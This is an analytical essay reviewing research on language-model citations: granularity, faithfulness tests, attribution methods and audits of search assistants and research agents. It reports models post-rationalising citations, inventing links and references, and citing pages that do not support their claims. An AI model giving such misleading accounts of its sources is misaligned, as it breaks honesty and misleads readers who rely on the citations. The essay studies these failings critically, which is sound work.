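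An earlier version of Anthropic's *Citations* states that citations "are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This guarantees only that the quoted text exists. Developers who use the feature to extract data have to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because Anthropic guarantees neither.

One of the worked examples shows that citations can leave out the part of a reply that answers the question. A customer who has just placed an order with a made-up pet shop asks for the tracking number. The reply cites two sentences from the help pages, which explain that the number arrives by email once an order ships. It then concludes, without a citation, that this order probably hasn't shipped yet. That conclusion answers the customer and is a reasonable inference, but no sentence in the documents states it.

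The pointer also leads to text that software extracted, which can differ from the printed page. In one PDF example, the hyphen in "self-improvement" becomes a control character. A scanned PDF with no extractable text can't be cited.

Anthropic (2025) reports that, in its internal tests, the feature raised recall by up to 15% over most developers' own implementations. The announcement doesn't compare answer accuracy with and without the feature. It also describes the citations as the passages that Claude "uses to generate responses", but a valid pointer to a passage can't establish that Claude used it.

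Pointing to a sentence by number takes far fewer tokens than quoting it and rules out copying errors, but it makes mistakes harder to detect. A garbled quotation still shows roughly which sentence was intended, and FullCite's alignment depends on this. A wrong number leads to a genuine sentence about something else, with no trace of the intended one.

A pointer can also carry other information. In *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model labels each cited sentence as a quotation, a compression or an inference. George Harrison's age, worked out from two dates, would be an inference, and the reader would know from the label to expect some arithmetic. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to produce these labels and found that models handle quotation well but struggle with inference, where a reader needs the most help.

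### How much text a pointer should cover

*Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, from April 2026, tests how large the numbered units should be. The researchers split long documents into units of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and four models cited them by number. The prompt contained the same text each time. The table compares single sentences with the size that gave each model its best citation F1.

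| Model | Best size (sentences) | Change in citation F1 | Accuracy with single sentences | Accuracy at best size | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 8 | +27.8% | 0.631 | 0.617 | −2.3% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 32 | +58.8% | 0.564 | 0.566 | +0.3% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 32 | +25.5% | 0.719 | 0.724 | +0.8% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 16 | +18.2% | 0.590 | 0.616 | +4.4% |

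The changes are relative, so Llama-70B's accuracy rose by only half a point and Llama-8B's fell by 1.4 points. Citation quality changed a lot, with little effect on accuracy.

Larger units bring in more text, so the researchers also compared citations that covered similar numbers of sentences. The best size was then usually four or eight sentences, but it depended on the task. Llama-70B did best with four on questions that combine separate facts, and with 16 on summaries of government reports. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* argues that single sentences do worse because they often lack necessary context. If one sentence names a person and the next gives "his" relationship to someone else, neither supports the claim alone.

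Part of the gain may come from the metric, which counts a unit as relevant if anything in it is relevant. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences, of which three are relevant and together establish the claim. Scored as eight separate units, the sentences have a precision of 3/8 and an F1 of 0.55, but scored as a single unit, both figures are 1.

The researchers reply that recall doesn't depend on how the text is divided, and that recall fell at the largest unit sizes in 14 of 16 comparisons. This is good evidence that units can be too large. It is weaker evidence that single sentences are too small, since much of the improvement from enlarging small units came from precision. For GPT-OSS-120B, with 16 to 31 sentences cited, precision rose from 0.31 with units of two sentences to 0.85 with units of 16.

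Choosing the best size in hindsight could also exaggerate the benefit. To test this, the researchers picked one size for each dataset using half the questions and applied it to the other half. Citation F1 still rose by 16% to 30%. They didn't measure which size people find easiest to check, although ease of checking was the original argument for citing single sentences.

### Markers that disturb the answer

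Writing a citation can also affect the text around it. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on answers with bracketed citation numbers, and again on the same answers with the numbers removed. The version trained with citations gave less correct answers. They suggest that a bracketed number means little to the model, so it interrupts the flow of the text and draws attention away from the content, but they don't test this directly.

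C2-Cite gives each citation marker some meaning. A model represents every token as a vector, and C2-Cite replaces the marker's usual vector with the average of the vectors for the words in the cited document. A small classifier predicts when a citation is needed, and the model then picks the document whose vector fits best. Training also encourages the model to attend to earlier markers when it processes later words.

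On ASQA, this raised correctness from 41.2 to 48.8 and citation F1 from 47.1 to 75.3, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The document-based vectors seem to matter a great deal, since replacing them with ordinary ones lowered correctness to 40.9 and citation F1 to 48.8. But on QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have many correct answers, correctness fell from 16.0 to 13.8. Yu and colleagues show that a poor citation format can reduce accuracy, and that a better one can sometimes recover the loss.

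### Right answers with the wrong evidence

Pointers become harder to get right when the model has to find its evidence in page images. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models PDFs averaging 41 pages and asked 1,897 questions about them. Each answer had to include the page and the coordinates of a box around the paragraph, table or figure that supported it.

FullCite's strict score counts an answer only if it is correct and its evidence is good, so it measures how often both are true of the same answer, which separate averages don't show. The answer counts as correct if a judge model gives it at least 4 out of 5. The evidence passes if the judge also gives it at least 4, or if the boxes contain at least 60% of the elements needed to answer the question.

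| Model | Answer score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |

The first four models' answer scores are within three points of each other, but their strict scores span nearly 60 points. The answer score is an average of grades, so subtracting the strict score from it doesn't give the exact share of correct answers with bad evidence, but that share must be large for Qwen3.6-Plus.

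The ranking calls for some caution because Ma and colleagues used Gemini models to help assemble the reference evidence, which may favour models that choose evidence in a similar way. They also used one of the tested models, Qwen3-VL-235B, as the judge.

Ma and colleagues sorted the failures behind several models' low scores and found that 35% to 52% came from a box on the wrong page or around the wrong element. Only 1% to 5% came from a box with imprecise edges around the right element.

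## Whether the cited passage produced the answer

A model that learned George Harrison's age in training can answer "25" and then cite whichever supplied passage agrees. This is called *post-rationalisation*. A reader can't detect it, because the output would look the same if the model had calculated the age from the two dates.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the document was among those supplied, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. One document says that Berlin is the capital, and another says that Berlin has the best nightlife. Citing the first document could be genuine or post-rationalised. Citing the nightlife document would reveal post-rationalisation, because only the word "Berlin" connects it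 to the answer.

### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues created more documents like the one about nightlife. They gave Command R+ questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. Cohere trained this 104-billion-parameter model to answer with citations. The researchers took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and ran the question again. The phrase had no facts around it there, so they assumed that if the model cited that document, it was only matching words.

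| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document that the model had not cited | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The 12% is 116 of 936 cases, and leaves out reruns in which the phrase did not reappear in the answer.

The abstract describes the 57% as a share of citations that lack faithfulness, but it measures how often a planted phrase led the model to cite the wrong passage, not how many of its ordinary citations are unfaithful. The test also covers only how the model chose its citation, not how it reached its answer. Command R+ could have taken "Emperor penguin" from the right passage and then cited the wrong one.

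Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. Across tests that planted phrases in passages the model had not cited, it switched its citation in this way for 14.0% of statements on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other Wikipedia-based datasets, and 2.9% on one based on web text.

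The citation format may partly explain why these rates are lower than 57%. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the doctored passage had to replace the correct one, whereas Command R+ could cite several documents for the same phrase.

They also ran a control without the planted phrase. When they chose passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, and counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited the doctored passage in 58 of 69 cases on Natural Questions. Without the phrase, it cited the passage in all 69, because they had chosen only passages it already cited. Counting only citations attached to the right sentence gave 9 of 69. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the planted phrase only, so their 55% may not have this flaw.

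Khan and Bhuyan then tested three versions of the same model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to search and answer questions. None was less likely to follow a planted phrase, and one was slightly more likely. This is unsurprising, since the training rewarded correct answers, not correct citations. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 percentage points or more. However, Khan and Bhuyan supplied the passages, so the results don't show how these models cite passages they find themselves.

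All these results have a more charitable reading. Once the phrase is in the passage, a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applies.

Evidence from inside a model makes word matching more plausible. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice on each question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation than to end the sentence. For a question about the capital of Uganda, copying the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question's wording was the same in both runs. The activation at the answer was not among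 the strongest influences.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on matching names and can happen in parallel with answering. In a further test, amplifying the components involved by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Their main experiments used one small model and very short documents, so the mechanism could differ in other models or with longer documents.

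### Changing the passage

A more direct test is to change a fact in the passage, such as Harrison's birth year, and see whether the answer changes with it.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They replaced a date or other number wherever it appeared in the supplied passages and asked the question again. Excluding answers that gave neither the original nor the replacement value, between 1.2% and 15.7% of answers came from memory, depending on the model. Among the five Qwen models, the share was lowest for the smallest model and highest for the largest (13.3%).

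The models with 3 billion parameters or more cited a source for 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as for their other answers. One model stated that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited two passages, even though the edit had changed the date to 1866.

The share depends on how far the edit moves the date:

| Change to the date | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Qwen, 14 billion parameters |
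|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the smallest change probably gives the best estimate for ordinary use. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model repeated the false value but marked it as doubtful. For example, it gave 2029 as the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, then added that the date might be an error. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passage. Leaving them out would raise that model's share from 13.3% to 20.0%.

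Small oversights in the editing also affect the results. In an earlier version of the test, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of each passage but not its title, so the title "2016 Summer Olympics" could still appear above a passage that gave the year as 2029. Fixing this lowered the share for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%.

They also found that NLI models could not tell whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This may well be true of ordinary citations, but it can't explain this result, because the edit had removed the remembered value from every passage. A good support check should have rejected these citations, so the result mainly shows that the NLI models failed to detect wrong dates.

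These tests provide little evidence about the strongest current models, which are far larger than the ones tested. However, testing a model by changing a passage requires only control over the documents and access to the answers, so a company could test a commercial model this way with its own files.

### Removing the passage

Another approach is to remove a passage and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. For a passage s,

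drop(s) = log P(answer | question, all passages) − log P(answer | question, all passages except s)

Suppose a model gives "25" a probability of 0.90 when it has passage P1, which contains both of Harrison's dates, and 0.30 without it. The drop is log 0.90 − log 0.30 = 1.10, so the passage tripled the probability. Now suppose the search also returns P2, which contains the same dates:

| P1 supplied | P2 supplied | Probability of "25" | Log odds |
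|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.91 | 2.31 |
| Yes | No | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| No | Yes | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| No | No | 0.30 | −0.85 |

Removing either passage alone lowers the log probability by only 0.01, but removing both lowers it by 1.11, because each passage can substitute for the other. Testing only single removals would therefore wrongly suggest that neither passage matters.

ContextCite, a method from MIT, removes random combinations instead. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, divide the supplied text into sources, usually sentences, and keep each with a probability of one half. They record the probability of the original answer in each run, then fit a simple model:

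log odds of the answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i was present and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ is that source's score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. ContextCite therefore needs few runs, and in one example 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

In the Harrison example, an ordinary least-squares fit to the four rows gives P1 and P2 a weight of 1.58 each, so it detects both. It still describes the model poorly, predicting a probability of 0.81 with one passage and 0.47 with neither, when the true values are 0.90 and 0.30. The fit adds a separate contribution for each passage, but here either passage adds almost nothing once the other is present.

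More copies make this worse. If five passages all contain the dates, only one random combination in 32 removes all five. A set of 32 runs would miss that combination about 36% of the time, and the method would then have little chance of finding that the passages matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn about redundant sources and suggest testing the fitted model on extra removals.

They also point out that a statement can depend on a source indirectly. If an answer first gives Harrison's dates and then his age, the model can work out the age from its previous sentence. Removing the passage while keeping that sentence would have little effect on "25", although the dates came from the passage.

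Removal is also unreliable when the model already knows the answer, because it measures only how much a passage adds to the answer's probability. If "25" has a probability of 0.90 with the passage and 0.88 without it, the passage gets a low score whether or not the model used it. This may be why ContextCite did no better than chance (AUROC 0.507) when Abbas and colleagues used it to detect answers that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave from memory.

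ContextCite works better for tracing the effect of misleading text. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a document, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. It can also find a sentence that the model misread, which a search for supporting evidence would miss.

The 32 runs take about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer, though they can run in parallel. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates single removals with less compute, partly by using a smaller model as a stand-in, but single removals have the redundancy problem described above. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead trains a scoring function once, using the model's attention to each source, and applies it to new answers without new removals.

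### Reading the model's internals

MIRAGE looks for influence in the model's own calculations. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe two steps. For each token of the answer, MIRAGE first compares the model's probabilities with and without the passages:

shift(i) = KL(probabilities with passages ‖ probabilities without passages)

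A large shift marks a token that depends on the passages. MIRAGE then finds which words in the passages were responsible. It compares the token the model wrote with the one it would have written without the passages, and uses gradients to measure how sensitive the gap between their probabilities is to each word. It cites the documents that contain the most influential words.

One of Qi and colleagues' examples shows how this differs from checking support. A model wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms, and cited a document about home security. That document describes using the code to stop a siren that has already gone off. An NLI model labelled the citation as supported, apparently because the wording was so similar, but MIRAGE found no document that had influenced the answer. On a second attempt, the model wrote about cancelling the alarm, and MIRAGE linked that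 answer to the document.

MIRAGE's citations agreed with human labels in up to 86.7% of cases, compared with 84.2% for an NLI model helped by machine translation. The annotators judged whether each document supported the answer and could not see what the model had used, so this agreement doesn't validate MIRAGE as a test of which documents influenced the answer.

The method requires access to the model's weights, and Qi and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Its first step can also miss a passage that repeats something the model would have predicted without it, since the probabilities then barely change. Abbas and colleagues tested a similar comparison at the token containing the disputed number. It identified answers produced from memory better than any removal method did (average AUROC about 0.79), but they concluded that it measures what a model had memorized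 rather than what it used to answer.

The distinction matters because models often follow a passage that contradicts the answer they give without it. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the original value without any passages in 220 cases, and in 191 of those it switched to the false value when shown the edited text.

### Does it help to write the evidence first?

GopherCite writes its quotation after its answer, so the quotation can't have produced the answer, although the page the quotation came from could have. RICHES and RetroLLM write their evidence first, so the evidence can influence the answer.

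But a model can also choose evidence to fit an answer already in its memory. Asked which festival in Jharkhand involves cattle worship, RICHES produced "Sohrai is a cattle festival of Jharkhand". It had to write the answer, "Sohrai", before the rest of the sentence. Jain and colleagues list this example as a strength, because a vector-based search returned a sentence about a different festival. Using memory is a good way to find evidence, but it means that evidence appearing before the answer doesn't prove that the answer came from it.

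1-PAGER does this visibly in the few paths that state the answer first. For a question about who was executed as an American spy, its path begins with "Nathan Hale" and continues with a phrase about the army during the American Revolution. *1-PAGER* suggests that the model had probably memorised such answers, though "Nathan Hale" is also a page title, and most training paths began with a title. Either way, the model wrote the name before it had narrowed the corpus at all.

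RICHES scored about the same as the closed-book baseline. This could mean that the evidence rarely changed the answers, or that it corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. The Ben Stone example shows that the constraint can change an answer, but only a count of the changes in each direction would help settle which explanation is right.

The case that cited passages influence the answers is stronger for RetroLLM. Its answers became much worse when a naive constraint made it copy irrelevant sentences, which could not have happened if the answers didn't depend on those sentences. RetroLLM also uses separate search models, so its choice of evidence depends less on what the answering model learned in training.

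Changing the corpus would also be a good test for these systems, but RICHES might fail it because the model has to generate a sentence in order to retrieve it. If someone edited the index to give Shirley Temple a different government post, the model might assign the false sentence so low a probability that it generated another one instead. The same could happen with a true sentence about something that changed after the model's training.

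### Whether the reader needs to know

Someone who only wants to confirm Harrison's age can reasonably ignore whether the cited passage produced the answer, because the two dates establish the age either way. A passage's value as evidence depends on its contents and reliability, and neither changes with how the model came to cite it. Abbas and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a passage which did not produce the claim lacks "confirmatory power".

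The argument is weaker when sources disagree. Suppose seven passages in the corpus report that a treatment works, three report that it doesn't, and a model trained on older material answers from memory that it doesn't. If the model cites one of the three, the passage supports the answer, and a reader who checks it will find nothing wrong. But the model chose that passage because it agreed with the answer, so the reader can learn little from it about the balance of evidence. A model that picked one passage at random and based its answer on it could make the same mistake, so the reader needs to see the other passages even when the cited one produced the answer.

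Wallat and colleagues are more concerned about law and medicine, where documents are complex and checking whether they support an answer may require expertise. A reader who can't judge the passage may trust the answer because it seems to come from a reputable source, and that trust is misplaced if the answer came from the model's memory.

Whether the cited passage influenced the answer matters most to the people who maintain a system. If a hospital corrects a dosage in its guidelines, a model that relies on memory may keep giving the old dosage while citing the new document. But an answer based on the cited passage can still be false. After Abbas and colleagues edited the passages, one model followed the edited text and reported that the first iPhone came out in 1967.

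### Matching an answer to the training data

If an answer came from the model's memory, readers may want to know which training documents were behind it. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for the exact wording of their answers. One model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses an index that sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match that starts at a given word of the answer, the program looks up where the rest of the answer would fall in this order. The text with the longest shared beginning must be next to that point, so each starting word needs only one lookup. The program then keeps the matches made up of the rarest tokens, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and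 ranks the documents by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response of 458 tokens.

In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace found web pages containing the same words. A user can open a page to check the claim, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the output or as citations for it.

One reason is the redundancy problem from the Harrison example on a much larger scale. Many pages give the date of the Space Needle, so the model would almost certainly have learned it without any one of them. It could also have learned the fact from pages that word it differently, and then produced a common phrasing on its own. Testing whether a document mattered would require retraining the model without it, whereas testing a passage in a prompt only requires running the model again. Methods that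 estimate the effect of removing training documents take too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

A missing match doesn't rule out a source either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on stretches of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On stretches longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the code into short fragments that occurred in many documents, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first.

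## Search assistants and research agents whose citations have been audited

Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT search both answer questions from the open web and link to the pages they cite. Research agents run dozens of such searches and write a report with links throughout. Most of these products don't guarantee that a cited page exists or that it supports the claim. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* describes overviews as "built to surface information that is backed up by top web results", which is a design goal rather than a check on each sentence.

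### A corpus that changes, disappears and competes for citations

Anyone can check a citation to a dated copy of Wikipedia against the text the system used, but a live page may have changed by the time a reader opens it. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found that the cited pages supported only 48% of claims in the climate category, which was mostly weather forecasts. They attribute the low figure to the pages having changed in the hours or days before their program downloaded them. Google may well have reported the forecasts correctly.

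People also write pages to be cited. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, studied 468,037 citations in answers to commercial questions. Between pages on the same website, the question-and-answer blocks and summary boxes that consultants recommend made no significant difference. Pages whose wording matched the questions people asked earned more citations, but that match doesn't depend on whether a page is true.

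The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a network of 215,128 machine-made "best software" pages became a leading source for Perplexity's product recommendations. The figures come from a blog's account of a research firm's audit, so they deserve some caution. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports a similar problem in politics. NewsGuard, which sells reliability labels for news sites, found that 48.2% of 168 election answers cited a partisan site made to look like local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. An answer that accurately repeats one of these pages would still count as supported by its citation.

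### Invented sources are less of the problem than they were

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reports an early audit in which people rated answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

Two years later, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. The researchers chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, reports that the tools fabricated links, cited copied versions of articles and rarely declined to answer when they should have.

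A broken link may be invented, or it may have led to a real page that no longer exists. To tell which, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up each broken link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. The table shows four of the ten systems they compared this way.

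| System | Invented (%) | Real but gone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 13.3 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI deep research | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 3.2 | 5.2 |

Rao and colleagues describe their figures for invented links as lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented, which pushes the figures up.

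These failures are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of confirmed broken links in final answers fell below 1%, although the tool could not classify another 10% to 20%. They also suggest that OpenAI's agent may have invented fewer links because it could cite only pages it had visited. Chen and Koudas found a pattern consistent with such a rule in a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, which cited only pages that its own search had returned.

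Newer systems more often cite a real source that doesn't support the claim than invent a source. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 citations by biomedical research agents and found that 0.7% of the identifiers were invented, while 15.9% of the real ones led to a paper that did not support the claim. The rate of invention depends on the model. About 15% of the identifiers from GLM-5.1 did not exist, and many of these were clinical trial numbers the model had produced from memory.

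*BizSage* (2026) compares its own research agent with others. It found only five invented references from a rival system, but about 40% of that system's valid references came from unrelated fields. Invented references are still a problem outside these products. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an audit that estimated about 146,000 of them in preprints and journal articles from 2025, where later research agents may find them.

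### How *Cited but Not Verified* checks a report

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in the same kind of research agent. For each question, the agent searched the web and wrote a report with links. An ordinary program then split the report into sentences, found links in several formats, and paired each sentence with its links. It also paired a link at the end of a passage with the preceding sentences that had no link of their own.

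The program downloaded every cited page and ran three separate checks:

- **Link works.** The page has to load. Missing pages, paywalls and blocked access all count as failures.
- **Relevant content.** A judge model reads up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether it covers the same topic as the sentence.
- **Fact check.** A judge model compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The sentence passes if the page supports it or is consistent with it, and fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain.

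Onweller and colleagues call the result of the last check "factual accuracy", but it measures support, whether or not the sentence is true.

The pairing rule probably lowers the scores. Suppose a report gives George Harrison's birth date, the release date of his album, and the city where he recorded part of it in three sentences, with one link after the third. If the linked page covers only the recording, the first two sentences fail, although the model may have meant the link only for the last. A sentence that needs two pages can also fail on both, because the judge checks one page at a time. ALCE avoids the second problem by joining a sentence's sources before testing them.

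Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often its decisions matched human judgments.

### Working links, relevant pages and missing facts

The table shows the 11 commercial models. "Completed" is the share of questions for which the model produced a report with valid citations. The last column multiplies this share by the support score, so a failed report counts roughly as one with no supported claims.

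| Model | Completed (%) | Link works (%) | Relevant (%) | Supported (%) | Supported × completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 | 69.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 | 50.6 |
| Codex | 100.0 | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
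| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 | 38.9 |

Nearly every link worked and most pages were on topic, but for five of the 11 models, fewer than 54% of the pairs passed the fact check. GPT-5.4 had one broken link in 2,159 but failed the fact check more often than it passed. A reader who only opens the link and glances at the page would miss most of these failures.

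The three open-weight models did worse, mainly because they completed only 17% to 40% of their reports.

Onweller and colleagues describe 130 questions, but the sample may have been smaller. Haiku's completion rate of 83.3% doesn't correspond to a whole number of reports out of 130, while the completion rates of all 14 models fit 30 questions. If there were only 30, Haiku's score comes from 25 reports, and gaps of a few points between models could be noise.

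### Do more citations mean less support?

Onweller and colleagues conclude that when a provider's models cite more, the cited sources support their claims less well. They suggest that a model drawing on many passages is more likely to mix them up. That is plausible, but the comparison between providers is weak evidence for this explanation.

They give few citation counts. They report that GPT-5 Mini had the most citations, at 1,272, but also list 2,159 link checks for GPT-5.4. The two figures may count different things, since one sentence can have several links. Without counts for the Anthropic and Google models, readers can't test the relationship across providers.

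The difference between providers, an average support score of 62% for Anthropic and 50% for OpenAI, also comes mostly from two models. OpenAI's models scored between 39% and 59%, and three of Anthropic's five fall in the same range. Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, differ by almost 23 points, more than the two companies' averages do.

Differences in task completion also make the support scores harder to compare. Among the commercial models, those that completed more reports tended to have lower support scores (a correlation of about −0.66). A model that fails on the hardest questions is scored only on the easier ones. Counting failed reports as zero puts Haiku below GPT-5.2, though Opus 4.5 keeps a 10-point lead over every other model.

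A better test holds the model fixed. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, supported (%) | Claude Opus 4.6, supported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Support fell in both models while links and relevance stayed above 92%, so a difference between models or companies can't explain the drop. But Onweller and colleagues don't say how many citations each figure covers, and the figures in the first row could come from counts as small as 11 out of 14 and 4 out of 5. The scores also don't match the main test well. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the main test, where commercial models made 73 to 211 tool calls, but between 17% and 37% in this test, with limits of 70 to 150 calls.

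Even if the decline is real, its cause is unclear. An agent that has searched 100 times can write longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support than the general claims it would write after two searches. Testing whether this explains the decline would require asking for the same claims at every search depth.

The share of links that a system invents seems to depend less on how many it gives than on how the system works. In tests by Rao and colleagues, OpenAI's deep research agent gave about 41 links per question, while GPT-4o with search gave about four and invented a larger share of them.

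### Where the errors enter

Research agents often divide the work among several model calls. One part searches, another takes notes, and an *orchestrator* assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three such open-source systems by comparing each part's output with its input.

| Task | System | Sentences or snippets with errors (%) |
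|---|---|---|
| Copying snippets from a page | AI-Q | 3.8 |
| Copying snippets from a page | MS-Agent | 6.4 |
| Summarising one page | MS-Agent | 0.9 |
| Summarising one page | TrajectoryKit | 14.9 |
| Summarising several pages together | AI-Q | 62.0 |

The snippets were copied word for word, so their only possible error was missing context, as when a sentence misleads without the one before it. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages had even fewer errors, so copying wasn't essential for accuracy. Problems arose when AI-Q combined pages.

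In AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% of the errors arose at the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its input did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source or relying on a note without one. Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and replaced the notes with the original snippets. Citation recall rose by 5 points, and the reports did not get worse.

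These results come from 20 research questions, and the automatic judge matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. The rates are therefore rough, but judging errors alone would not easily explain the gap between 4% and 62% within AI-Q.

### One claim in nine in Google's AI Overviews

In November 2026, Petrova reported in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that the cited pages did not support one claim in nine. The figure comes from Xu and colleagues, who ran 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them.

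A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into single claims and compared each with the full text of every page the overview cited. It classified 98,020 claims:

| Verdict | Share of claims (%) |
|---|---|
| A page states the claim | 84.6 |
| A page supports it in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4 |
| The pages conflict | 1.4 |
| A page contradicts it | 2.7 |
| No page mentions it | 7.0 |

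Before rounding, the last three rows add up to 11.0% of claims. Two people checked 100 of the verdicts and, after settling their disagreements with each other, agreed with 98, which is unusually good for an automatic judge. However, the program that extracted the claims missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of overviews.

The true rate may be lower than 11%, because Xu and colleagues did not download pages from social media and video sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is generous, because some of those claims contradicted a page that the judge did read.

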